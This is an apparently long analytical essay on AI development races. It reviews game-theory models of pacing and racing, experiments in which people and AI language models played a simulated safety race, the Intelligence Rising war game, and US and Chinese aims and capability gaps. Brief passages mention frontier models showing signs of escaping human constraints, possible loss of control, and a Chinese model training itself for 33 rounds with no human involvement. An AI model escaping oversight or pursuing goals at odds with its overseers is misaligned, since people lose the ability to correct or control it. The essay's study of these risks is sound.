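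Between the limits, the firms are in a stag hunt, so a firm does not gain by slowing down if its rival always races. In one example, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then has to race anyway. It earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had never slowed.

When the hazard is above the upper limit, a firm in the lead would slow down for a while even if its rival always raced. Its restraint would keep both firms out of danger until the rival caught up, and with the hazard that high, this period of safety would be worth more to the firm than the lead it gave up.

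Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed by keeping to the threshold. If safety advanced at three-quarters of full speed, the limits would fall to 5 and 10 percent, and firms facing a hazard of 8 percent could pace. Patience also helps if the hazard grows as AI gets further ahead of safety, since patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later on. But neither faster safety research nor patience guarantees restraint. If the hazard grows steadily with AI's lead over safety, racing can remain stable no matter how close safety research comes to full speed.

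Pacing also has to begin before AI gets too far ahead of safety. Suppose that in the original example the hazard is 15 percent and the firms value next year's profits about a fifth less than this year's. If they are level with each other but already above the threshold, they will pause if safety can catch up within about 15 months, and race if it would take longer. They would not voluntarily halt for the decades that Scher and colleagues think alignment might need.

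### Progress that a rival cannot see

AI companies usually develop and test models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only on release. A firm that secretly stops pacing can then race for the whole delay before its rival responds. By then it has a lead the rival cannot close, because neither firm can go faster than full speed.

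With the same numbers as before, pacing is stable only if the delay is no longer than this:

| Hazard | Longest delay at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| 10% a year | No delay at all |
| 11% a year | 8 months |
| 12% a year | 17 months |
| 15% a year | 4 years |
| 20% a year or more | Any delay |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. Fudenberg and Koh take this as an argument for evaluators who work inside companies, such as those from the nonprofit METR, because they can report progress before release. Their argument supports the first part of Amodei's plan, though the firms might race even without secrecy.

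The assumption that unreleased models bring no benefit is doubtful, since companies already use them to write code and do research. If a hidden lead also speeds up the next model, cheating is more rewarding and the acceptable delays are shorter than in the table.

### Why the models disagree about voluntary restraint

Tan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's both include a disaster that harms the two sides equally, but they reach different conclusions because holding back has different effects. In Tan's model, a player that holds back faces the same risk of disaster and gets a smaller share of the prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the rival can see the slowdown and match it, which removes the danger. If the rival is certain to race and the hazard is in the middle range, Fudenberg and Koh's firms race, as Tan's players do.

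The models also differ on whether a player can respond to being cheated. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can threaten to start racing again, but in Tan's model the first deployment ends the game, so a threat to respond later can't deter anyone.

Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, lies between these cases, because stopping is permanent but a firm can still react when its rival stops. In one example, the hazard starts at 20 percent a year and rises rapidly. If market shares did not depend on who was ahead, the firms would stop after about one year, when the hazard reached 30 percent. If shares do depend on it, the firms continue for 1.9 to 3.5 years, and the hazard can reach 80 percent. Rivalry makes them accept far more danger, but they still stop eventually if each can immediately see what the other does.

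Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model seems closer to the present competition, in which companies release one AI model after another and can react to what their rivals do. Tan's model would fit a final step that gave whoever took it a decisive advantage. Companies might therefore pace themselves successfully for years, then rush once they believed such a step was close. An agreement would be more secure if it stopped them well short of that step or guaranteed the loser a large share of the prize.

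### Safety research that ends the waiting

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress encourages restraint, but Stafford and colleagues find that it can also discourage restraint. In their model, two states gradually learn about a technology, and they can use it without risk once they reach the highest of three levels of knowledge. Until then, a state can wait or deploy the most powerful version it can build. At the middle level, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

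In one example, one state is ahead, and losing the race is 30 percent as bad as a disaster. Both states can be content to wait if deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent. If the risk is below about 17 percent, each state deploys its most powerful version immediately. Research that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because the states would stop waiting. Further cuts would reduce the danger again.

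Stafford and colleagues suggest that autonomous weapons might follow this pattern. In 2022 they noted that the major powers had held back from fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade governments to use them while the risks were still substantial. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms that pace never go beyond what researchers have made safe, so progress in safety cannot lead them to take dangerous risks. Safety research is therefore more reliably useful when competitors have already agreed on a limit.

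The model also helps to explain why a gap between very hostile rivals can be dangerous. Stafford and colleagues compare them to runners near the end of a race. Runners far behind accept defeat, and those who are level can hope to win without cheating, but a runner slightly behind has a chance of winning only by cutting a corner. The leader may also deploy early, partly to prevent the disaster that a desperate rival might cause. In this model, the shared risk falls if the state slightly behind catches up, and reducing hostility never increases the risk. Armstrong and his co-authors thought close races the most dangerous, but the teams in their model did not have the option of waiting to learn more.

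### When rules help

If competitors will not wait voluntarily, a government might require them to take precautions. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when such a rule would leave the competitors better off. In their model, players develop AI over many rounds, earning a small benefit in each and a large prize for finishing first. Taking precautions costs money and slows a player down, but a player that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has won. Over time, players copy whoever is doing best.

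In a short race, the final prize matters much more than the benefits along the way. Suppose skipping precautions makes a player 1.5 times as fast. If everyone skips them, each player earns 1.5 times as much per round as if everyone had taken them, multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Everyone would therefore be better off if they all took precautions when the risk of disaster is above 33 percent.

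But careful players may still lose out to careless ones. Suppose half of a player's rivals are careful. A careful player splits the prize with a careful rival and gets nothing against a careless one, so it averages a quarter of the prize. A careless player wins the whole prize against a careful rival and splits it with a careless one, so it averages three-quarters, and it does so 1.5 times as fast. Caution then spreads only if the risk of disaster is above 78 percent.

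A rule therefore helps the players when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent they will be careful anyway, and below 33 percent they lose more from the rule than they would from the disasters it prevents. With more competitors, a rule also helps at higher levels of risk, because it is more likely that at least one of them will be careless.

That result assumes that everyone competes equally with everyone else. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated networks in which a few players have many more connections than the rest. Carelessness was less common in these networks, and rules were less necessary. They suggest that a regulator could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a minority of its members. But their networks had at least a hundred players, so the finding may not apply to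 a handful of leading AI companies.

In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than finishing first, and the players can be too cautious. Suppose two players share a benefit of 4 in each round, precautions reduce a careful player's earnings by 1, and a careless player has a 50 percent chance of being caught and earning nothing that round. Two careful players then earn 1 each per round, while two careless ones earn an average of 1.5 each before allowing for disasters. Both would therefore earn more by being careless if the risk of disaster were below 33 percent, but the chance of being caught makes caution spread whatever that risk is. Han and colleagues conclude that a government might sometimes need to encourage risk-taking in such a race.

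This advice suits setbacks that a company can survive. In the model, a player loses at most its winnings in a disaster, and harm to anyone outside the race is left out. If a disaster in the short race also made each player lose nine times what a careful player would earn, everyone would do better to be careful once the risk passed about 5 percent, rather than 33 percent.

The distinction between short and long races also matches an existing disagreement about AI. Aschenbrenner's sprint to superintelligence resembles the short race, in which players who fear coming second neglect safety unless someone makes them take precautions. Ding's marathon to spread AI through the economy resembles the long race, in which players have much less to fear from coming second and customers can partly replace regulation by rejecting unsafe products.

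## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

The formal models describe what players should do if they understand the game and calculate well. Researchers can have people play such a game, pay them according to the result, and watch what they do. The stakes are tiny compared with those of a real race, but researchers can change one condition at a time and see whether behaviour changes.

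### How groups lose the better equilibrium

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran a classic experiment on this problem, published as *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In each of ten rounds, students in groups of 14 to 16 secretly chose a number from 1 to 7. A player's pay rose with the lowest number anyone in the group chose and fell with the player's own number. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

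This game is a stag hunt with many players. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whatever it is, and everyone does best if that number is 7. Nobody can gain by cheating the others, so the only reason to choose a low number is doubt about what they will do. That doubt was enough to bring the lowest choice in every group down to 1 within a few rounds, where it stayed, and by the last round most players were choosing 1.

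Group size helps explain this. A player who chooses 7 instead of 1 gains 60 cents if everyone else chooses 7 and loses 60 cents if anyone chooses 1. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that all the others will do the same. A single partner must be 50 percent likely to choose 7, but in a group with 14 others who decide independently, each must be 95 percent likely. When the same two people played together repeatedly, most pairs did reach 7.

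Two governments may therefore find restraint easier than a whole industry would. If five companies were in this game, each would need to be 84 percent sure that each of the other four would show restraint. But the students who played in pairs could risk choosing 7, because they would lose only a few cents and could try again in the next round. A government can't build trust that way if it expects any lead its rival gains to be permanent.

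### An unknown danger point

In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had players in groups of ten choose how much of their money to contribute to preventing a disaster that would cost all of them. Before deciding, players could propose a group target and pledge contributions, but neither the target nor the pledges were binding.

When players knew exactly how much the group had to contribute to prevent the disaster, most groups prevented it. Uncertainty about how much damage the disaster would do made little difference. When players knew only a range for the required total, groups still proposed ambitious targets, but their members contributed far too little to meet them.

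A simplified version of the game shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose each of ten players would lose 15 in a disaster, and they can prevent it by giving a total of 50. If the other nine have given 5 each, the tenth does best to give 5 too, because giving even 1 less would cause the disaster. If the loss could be anything from 10 to 20, the tenth player would still be giving 5 to avoid an average loss of 15.

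If the damage is certain but the amount needed to prevent it could be anything from 0 to 100, each unit a player gives lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth 0.15 to the giver and 1.50 to the whole group, but it costs the giver 1. The stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma, because each contribution helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

In later experiments, published in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation often returned when they narrowed the range of uncertainty enough. In the simplified game, this happens when the range is narrower than 15, because each unit then lowers the chance of disaster enough that the person who gives it gains more than they give up.

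In AI, the equivalent unknown is how capable a system can become before it causes a catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model assumes that both firms know where this point lies, and Barrett and Dannenberg's groups succeeded when they had the equivalent knowledge. If developers know only that the point lies somewhere ahead, each further advance slightly increases the danger to everyone while greatly increasing one company's profits. Research that located the danger point might then encourage cooperation more than further evidence of how bad a catastrophe would be.

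A severe enough disaster can give players a reason to cooperate even when they don't know the threshold. In the simplified game, if each player would lose more than 100 in the disaster, every unit would be worth giving even with the widest range of possible thresholds. People who expect extinction may therefore be willing to hold back without knowing where the danger begins. An agreed limit on AI ability would give competitors a known threshold, but slightly exceeding it would not by itself cause a disaster, so the limit would need inspectors and penalties to have the same effect as a known danger point.

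### A race played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned Han's model of short and long races into a game for people recruited online. Two players each run a company and choose in every round between safe development, which moves the company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also has a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one.

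The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end wins 100, or the two share the prize if they are level. A winner, or either player in a tie, may then suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. A player who was unsafe in every round faces the maximum risk, which is 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game, and one who was unsafe in a third of the rounds faces a third of that. The loser faces no risk of a setback.

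The table shows what a player would earn on average in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe, safe rival | Unsafe once, safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

At the two higher levels, a careful pair earns far more than a careless one. But care is hard to maintain because, as the last column shows, one unsafe round is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and it adds little risk. The game rewards being slightly less careful than the other player, as Armstrong's model does when two teams are even.

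Between June 2024 and July 2025, 340 people completed the experiment. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 percent. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent had no measurable effect, although it cut the average earnings of a pair that always chose unsafe development by three-quarters. Players who had chosen riskier gambles in a separate task did not play less safely than others. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted both effects before collecting the data.

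They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to follow their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had played unsafe in the previous round. This fits a stag hunt, in which expecting the other player to be careless is a reason to be careless, but it is weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction would have been. The link was smaller and just missed the usual standard of significance in the statistical model they had planned in advance, which allows for differences between pairs.

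The evidence for the claim in the title is even weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often on average. But in the fullest analysis, being behind clearly encouraged unsafe play only after a round in which both players had been safe. For players who had just been unsafe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. The rules also give a player who is behind little to lose by being careless, because losers keep the extra earnings and can't suffer a setback.

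The risk in this game is private, which is its largest difference from the race it represents. A setback ruins only the player who took the chance, whereas a catastrophe would harm careful and careless developers alike. The experiment is therefore better evidence about accidents that one company would suffer alone, such as a failed product, than about loss of control. If the danger were shared, players might take fewer risks to protect each other, or they might take more because they reason, as Tan's players do, that a careless rival will expose them to the disaster anyway.

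Another limitation is that the prize was worth only £2, and people with so little to lose may gamble for fun. Neither player answered to a board or an electorate. The experiment does show that a large increase in a known risk can fail to make competitors more careful, even when they would bear the whole loss themselves.

### The same race played by AI models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the people in the earlier experiment with seven AI language models that played the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent.

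The models also reacted differently to the level of risk. This table shows the share of unsafe choices for people (excluding the first round) and for five of the models.

| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
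| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both sets of results can be compared with a formal model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At its main settings, the model predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People showed no such sudden change. The model came close to their behaviour only when Fernández Domingos and Han assumed that success had little influence on which strategies spread and that players often tried new ones at random. Claude Opus 5's behaviour did change abruptly, from almost always playing unsafe at the lowest risk to almost never doing so at the highest.

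GPT-5.4-nano's overall rate of 54 percent was almost the same as people's, but the opponent's last move, by far the best predictor of what people did next, predicted little of what GPT-5.4-nano did. People also varied much more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play and found people in all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Some of this difference is unsurprising, since the experiment included hundreds of different people but only copies of each model.

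Telling an AI model that its company's chief was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among human players, a person's own willingness to gamble had made almost no difference. If a government asked an AI model for advice during a race, the answer might therefore depend more on how officials worded the question than on which strategy was best.

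A model can also play plausibly without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17 percent of the time. Its rate of unsafe play varied from zero to about a third when they presented the same game through different stories. They did not give this test to the seven models they compared with people, so it is unclear how well those models understood the game.

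In races with three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano did so 83 to 87 percent of the time. Armstrong and his co-authors had predicted that more teams would usually increase the danger. These results neither support nor refute that prediction, because adding companies also changed the payoffs, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

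### A war game with governments and companies

War games are much less controlled than experiments, but they can include espionage, elections, treaties and military force. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, they choose their policies and research without knowing the other teams' choices, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

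A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Players across the games included students, academics, and staff from think tanks and AI companies. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Almost half of the games took place in Britain. Five games were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

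Three facilitators, who had also helped design the game, drew up the lessons. They had written records of only 17 games. Each listed recurring patterns, and they then combined their lists in a session led by a colleague who had not run any of the games. They used words instead of counts to report how often things happened.

| Event | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced when all research was public | Almost always |
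| Governments raced by backing companies | Most games |
| Governments raced each other directly | A large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | Quite a few games |
| Rivals agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly | A few games |
| Someone broke such an agreement | Usually, where there was one |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety fears | Never |

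How often races occurred in the game is weak evidence about the real world, because the designers built the game to resemble a race. They made AI progress faster than they expected in reality, gave teams their own conditions for winning, and arranged for companies to outpace governments that did not act early.

More surprisingly, no team delayed deployment, even though many players knew about the dangers and the facilitator explicitly offered the choice to wait in almost every game. Some teams did pause before reaching human-level AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this often prevented a catastrophe. This fits the pattern suggested earlier, in which competitors pace themselves until a decisive step seems close and then rush.

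When teams reached an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply. Cheating was harder when the teams had put more effort into verification, but usually at least one team cheated anyway. This may overstate how often governments would cheat, because the players knew the session was nearly over and nobody would have long to punish them.

The facilitators thought the best outcomes came when teams recognized the danger early, built trust over several years of game time, and then signed treaties with thorough verification. Talks that began near the end, under time pressure, usually failed. Cooperation also tended to require governments to take charge of their companies by nationalizing or partnering with them. In almost every game at least one team argued for safety, but that was not enough to produce a good outcome.

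Another condition was a promise that the winner would let the others govern themselves. Without it, the side that was behind could see the leader's success as a threat to its existence and attack. Such a promise would serve the same purpose as the guaranteed share of the prize in Tan's model. The facilitators became convinced that such promises were often necessary, but they did not know how to make a winner keep one.

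This evidence suggests what might matter but does not prove that it does. Players who built trust early may have been more willing to cooperate from the start. The facilitators relied partly on memory, and their own decisions also shaped what happened. Even after a successful agreement, a roll of the dice usually determined whether the final AI system was safe.

The attacks support part of the case for deterrence by sabotage, because they make it more believable that a government would try to disable a rival's project. But Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make the leader hold back, and in these games the leader had gone ahead despite it. Theft was even more common than sabotage. Late in the game, one side often led in AI research while the other led in hacking, so a single successful theft could erase a lead built over the whole session.

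A war game of this kind is most useful for finding sequences of events that planners have overlooked. It can't show how likely those sequences are, and it is a poor guide to what particular governments want. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, and more consistent, because American elections kept disrupting earlier commitments. But these portrayals reflect what the players imagined Chinese leaders would do. Most of the players were European or American, and the facilitators noticed that many were less comfortable playing the Chinese side.

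## Do the United States and China want the same thing?

People debating whether to slow down AI development also have to guess what Chinese leaders want. Thompson (2026) writes in *How China Thinks About AI* that many people who defended American strategy to him by saying that China won't slow down had just admitted they were not experts on China.

Neither country has a single aim. China's party leaders, ministries and companies emphasize different things, and American companies have described what they are trying to build more clearly than their government has.

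### China's leaders and ministries

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published the essay *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, in which Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan added, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

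*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It adds that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

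The warning is one sentence in a long essay. Qing Yuan gives more space to deepfakes, the gap between rich and poor countries, and the harm done by export controls. The essay recommends that countries build trust by cooperating first on less sensitive matters, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, but it does not propose slowing down. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the journal's website had published Zhong Yan's *Who Should Take the Blame for AI That May Get Out of Control?* (2026), which blamed the incident on America's neglect of safety and argued that the answer to such risks was certainly not to refuse to develop AI.

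Chinese state media have also published calls for a slower pace. In February Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the party's newspaper, People's Daily (2026), that it was better to slow down slightly and make superintelligence safe than to rush into disaster. He was giving his own opinion, but the party controls what its newspaper prints. His interview and the Qiushi essay therefore show that the party accepts public discussion of a slower pace, though not what Xi would give up.

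Chinese policy is mainly about using AI. Sheehan told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that the country's biggest recent AI policy, "AI+", applies it to fields such as manufacturing and scientific research. Some Chinese strategists also want to compete through exports. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di recommends using subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI.

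This emphasis does not rule out more ambitious aims. In 2017, the Chinese government's term for "general AI" could safely be read as AI with many uses. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* points out that China's new Five-Year Plan lists general AI separately from general-purpose large models, which makes that reading hard to defend.

China's ministries have done the most practical work on loss of control. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that a policy framework released in September added loss of control to its list of risks, and that officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Wang Ruomeng of the state planning agency said that no single company, industry or country could deal with AI safety alone. Thorbecke adds that the Communist Party has its own reason for caution, because uncontrolled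 AI could threaten its hold on power.

### What Chinese companies are trying to build

Alibaba has announced the most explicit Chinese plan for superintelligence. At its annual conference in September 2026, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the way to reach it was recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments, and trains itself on the results. Li (2026), in a DoNews report on the conference, writes that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max completed 33 rounds of this process over more than a month with no human involvement. These rounds, together with other training methods, raised its score on a widely used index from 40 to 45. Alibaba plans much larger models to "advance toward ASI", or artificial superintelligence.

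Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business. He predicted that machines would eventually do 1,000 times as much thinking as people, and Alibaba (2026) announced in the same press release that it would expand its data centres to more than 20 gigawatts by 2032 to meet the demand. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, emphasized raising productivity in "thousands of industries". A cloud company can profit from promising superintelligence whether or not it expects to build it. But Alibaba did devote a month of computing to a model that was training itself, which is better evidence of its intentions than a speech.

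Other Chinese developers have similar interests. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thompson reports that a leaked transcript of a May meeting with investors showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI.

From such statements, jacquesthibs concludes that Chinese companies are coming to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Parekh (2026) compares American and Chinese writing on AI risk and provides some support for this conclusion. Since 2024, leaders of the main American laboratories have written long essays about where AI is going and how it could go wrong, while their Chinese counterparts have not. This is weak evidence, because Chinese executives may have good reasons not to publish predictions about who will hold power.

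Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offers a different explanation in the ChinaTalk article. She finds that Chinese scientists do expect AI to improve itself, but gradually and through robots that learn from the physical world. Americans are more likely to imagine a sudden explosion driven by software alone. She suggests that each side's vision reflects what it already has. China is strong in robotics but short of chips, while the United States has plenty of chips but is weaker in robotics. If she is right, more chips could change what Chinese companies are trying to do.

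Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. He also thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can rely on American work on alignment and security. Alibaba's plan and Zhipu's goal support his first claim. The judgement that Chinese companies do not take superintelligence seriously looks weaker now than it did in 2025.

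### American aims

Trump's stated aim is to win. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) lists three things that supporters of the race want to win: research breakthroughs, control of the technology's standards, and the first AGI or superintelligence. A country could win one of these and lose the others. Trump's order renaming AI "Super Intelligence" gave regulators 60 days to define the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The name is therefore weak evidence that his government is trying to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

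The administration's actions are also hard to reconcile with some of its warnings. Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said it would be "all over" if China won, because a Chinese superintelligence could destroy American cyber and nuclear capabilities. Yet in December 2025 Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an advanced AI chip. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that the case against these sales depended on superintelligence being close. A government that expected superintelligence soon and thought it would be decisive would have had little reason to sell its rival the means to build it. The sales make more sense if the main aim is to dominate the market.

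American companies are much clearer about what they want to build. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Coxon was criticizing them, but Anthropic's own reports describe AI taking over more and more of the work of building AI.

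The evidence suggests that several American companies and at least one Chinese company are deliberately trying to build superintelligence. Their governments want to lead in AI but have not clearly committed to building superintelligence.

### How far apart the models are

Most public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare test scores. *Chinese AI Close on America's Heels* (Park, 2026) reports an overall ranking by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives earlier figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a more recent one. Other estimates measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes one by Mozilla,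 and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) considers how the gap may change. British and American government testers examined only hacking, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Source | Date | Gap between Chinese and American models |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6%, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year |
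| Shen | July 2026 | 32% against 76% on hacking tasks |
| Park | October 2026 | 3 points on an overall index |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% |
| Tom's Hardware | Not given | About 4 months, for models anyone can download |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Could reach 9 months |

Models with similar test scores can differ greatly in ability. If one model passes 98 percent of a test and another passes 95 percent, the second fails two and a half times as often. Scores also bunch together as a test becomes too easy, so the gap in points can shrink even when one model remains just as many months behind the other.

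Something like this may have happened in 2026. *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that experts already put the American lead at a few months in January. Mozilla's estimate is about the same, even though the percentages have fallen sharply. Early in the year, Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, said that the gap "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

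The hacking result shows that an overall score can also miss a gap in a dangerous skill. But that result may have dated quickly. Park reports that by October, DeepSeek ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity test. The two tests covered different models and may have measured different skills, so they don't show how much of the gap had closed.

### Why the real gap is hard to know

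Public tests cover only the models that companies have released. Suppose the best public Chinese models match what American companies released four months ago. If American companies use their models internally for six months before release and Chinese companies for one month, the real gap is nine months. If those delays are reversed, China is a month ahead.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long these delays are, and they could change. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three things that might happen when a Chinese company builds a model as capable as the one Anthropic held back in April. The company might release it, or the government might share it first with ministries and trusted companies. The model might also stay inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders would hear only rumours.

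Two countries may have equally good models, but the one with ten times the computing power can run ten times as many copies or experiments. Tuquero found that the United States has a commanding lead in both the quality and quantity of its chips. This could give it a larger advantage in automated research than the gap between the two countries' test scores suggests, though selling chips to China would reduce that advantage.

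Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their models, the learned numbers that anyone needs to run or modify them. This makes Chinese progress easier to inspect, but it also lets anyone, including American companies, build on a Chinese advance almost at once. These developers may not keep publishing weights. Thorbecke notes that Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest model closed.

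It is also unclear how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case an American one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the gap might widen. A country that keeps up by copying could stay four months behind for years and still be unable to take the lead, because it would then have no stronger model to copy.

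### If the aims differ

If China is not trying to build superintelligence, American companies may be racing mainly against each other, and an American pause would be much easier to justify. In the earlier model, where a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, suppose Washington thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China will not build superintelligence whatever the United States does. If China does want to build it, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that it would match an American pause. There would then be a 52 percent chance overall that China holds back, and the United States would do better to pause if the risk of catastrophe was above about 18 percent. If Washington were certain that China was trying, the threshold would be about 36 percent.

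However, a country that isn't racing today could start if its rival stopped. A fast follower would first catch up with its rival's existing models. It would then have to find the next advances itself, which would probably slow it down, but nobody knows by how much.

China might also lose less from a pause. If superintelligence were worth only half as much to China as to the United States, and a catastrophe were equally bad for both, a mutual pause would be worthwhile for China once the risk of catastrophe reached about 5 percent instead of 10. China could keep putting existing AI into factories and hospitals while development of more advanced systems was paused. It would be less willing to accept a limit that also stopped those uses.

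Even a pause that requires little sacrifice can look like a trap. In September Trump said that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and was "going to keep it that way", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A Chinese official who read this could easily take an American proposal to stop as an attempt to lock in the lead, especially if chip controls stayed in place. Qing Yuan already accuses unnamed countries of using security as an excuse to divide the industry, and says the resulting distrust has held up joint work on assessing risks.

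A limit on self-improvement may be the easiest to discuss without raising this suspicion, because it would restrict both sides' future work and bind the leader first. Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie has said recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. Amodei has proposed a speed limit on the same activity. But Tang does not speak for the Chinese government, and a company that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader.

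### What would change the assessment

Some of the most useful evidence would come from how Chinese companies use their scarce chips. If they took computing power away from paying customers to run longer experiments in AI self-improvement, it would be much harder to argue that they mainly want to apply AI. The table lists other signs to look for.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Chinese models keep up after losing access to American outputs | Chinese companies could lead, so an American pause would be riskier |
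| Chinese companies stop releasing their best models | Public estimates of the gap are no longer reliable |
| Xi repeats the Qiushi warning, or the planned law limits self-improvement | Chinese leaders might accept a shared limit |
| China buys more advanced chips and still concentrates on applications | Its aims do not come only from a shortage of chips |
| Washington stops selling advanced chips and takes charge of a project to build superintelligence | The American government has adopted its companies' goal |

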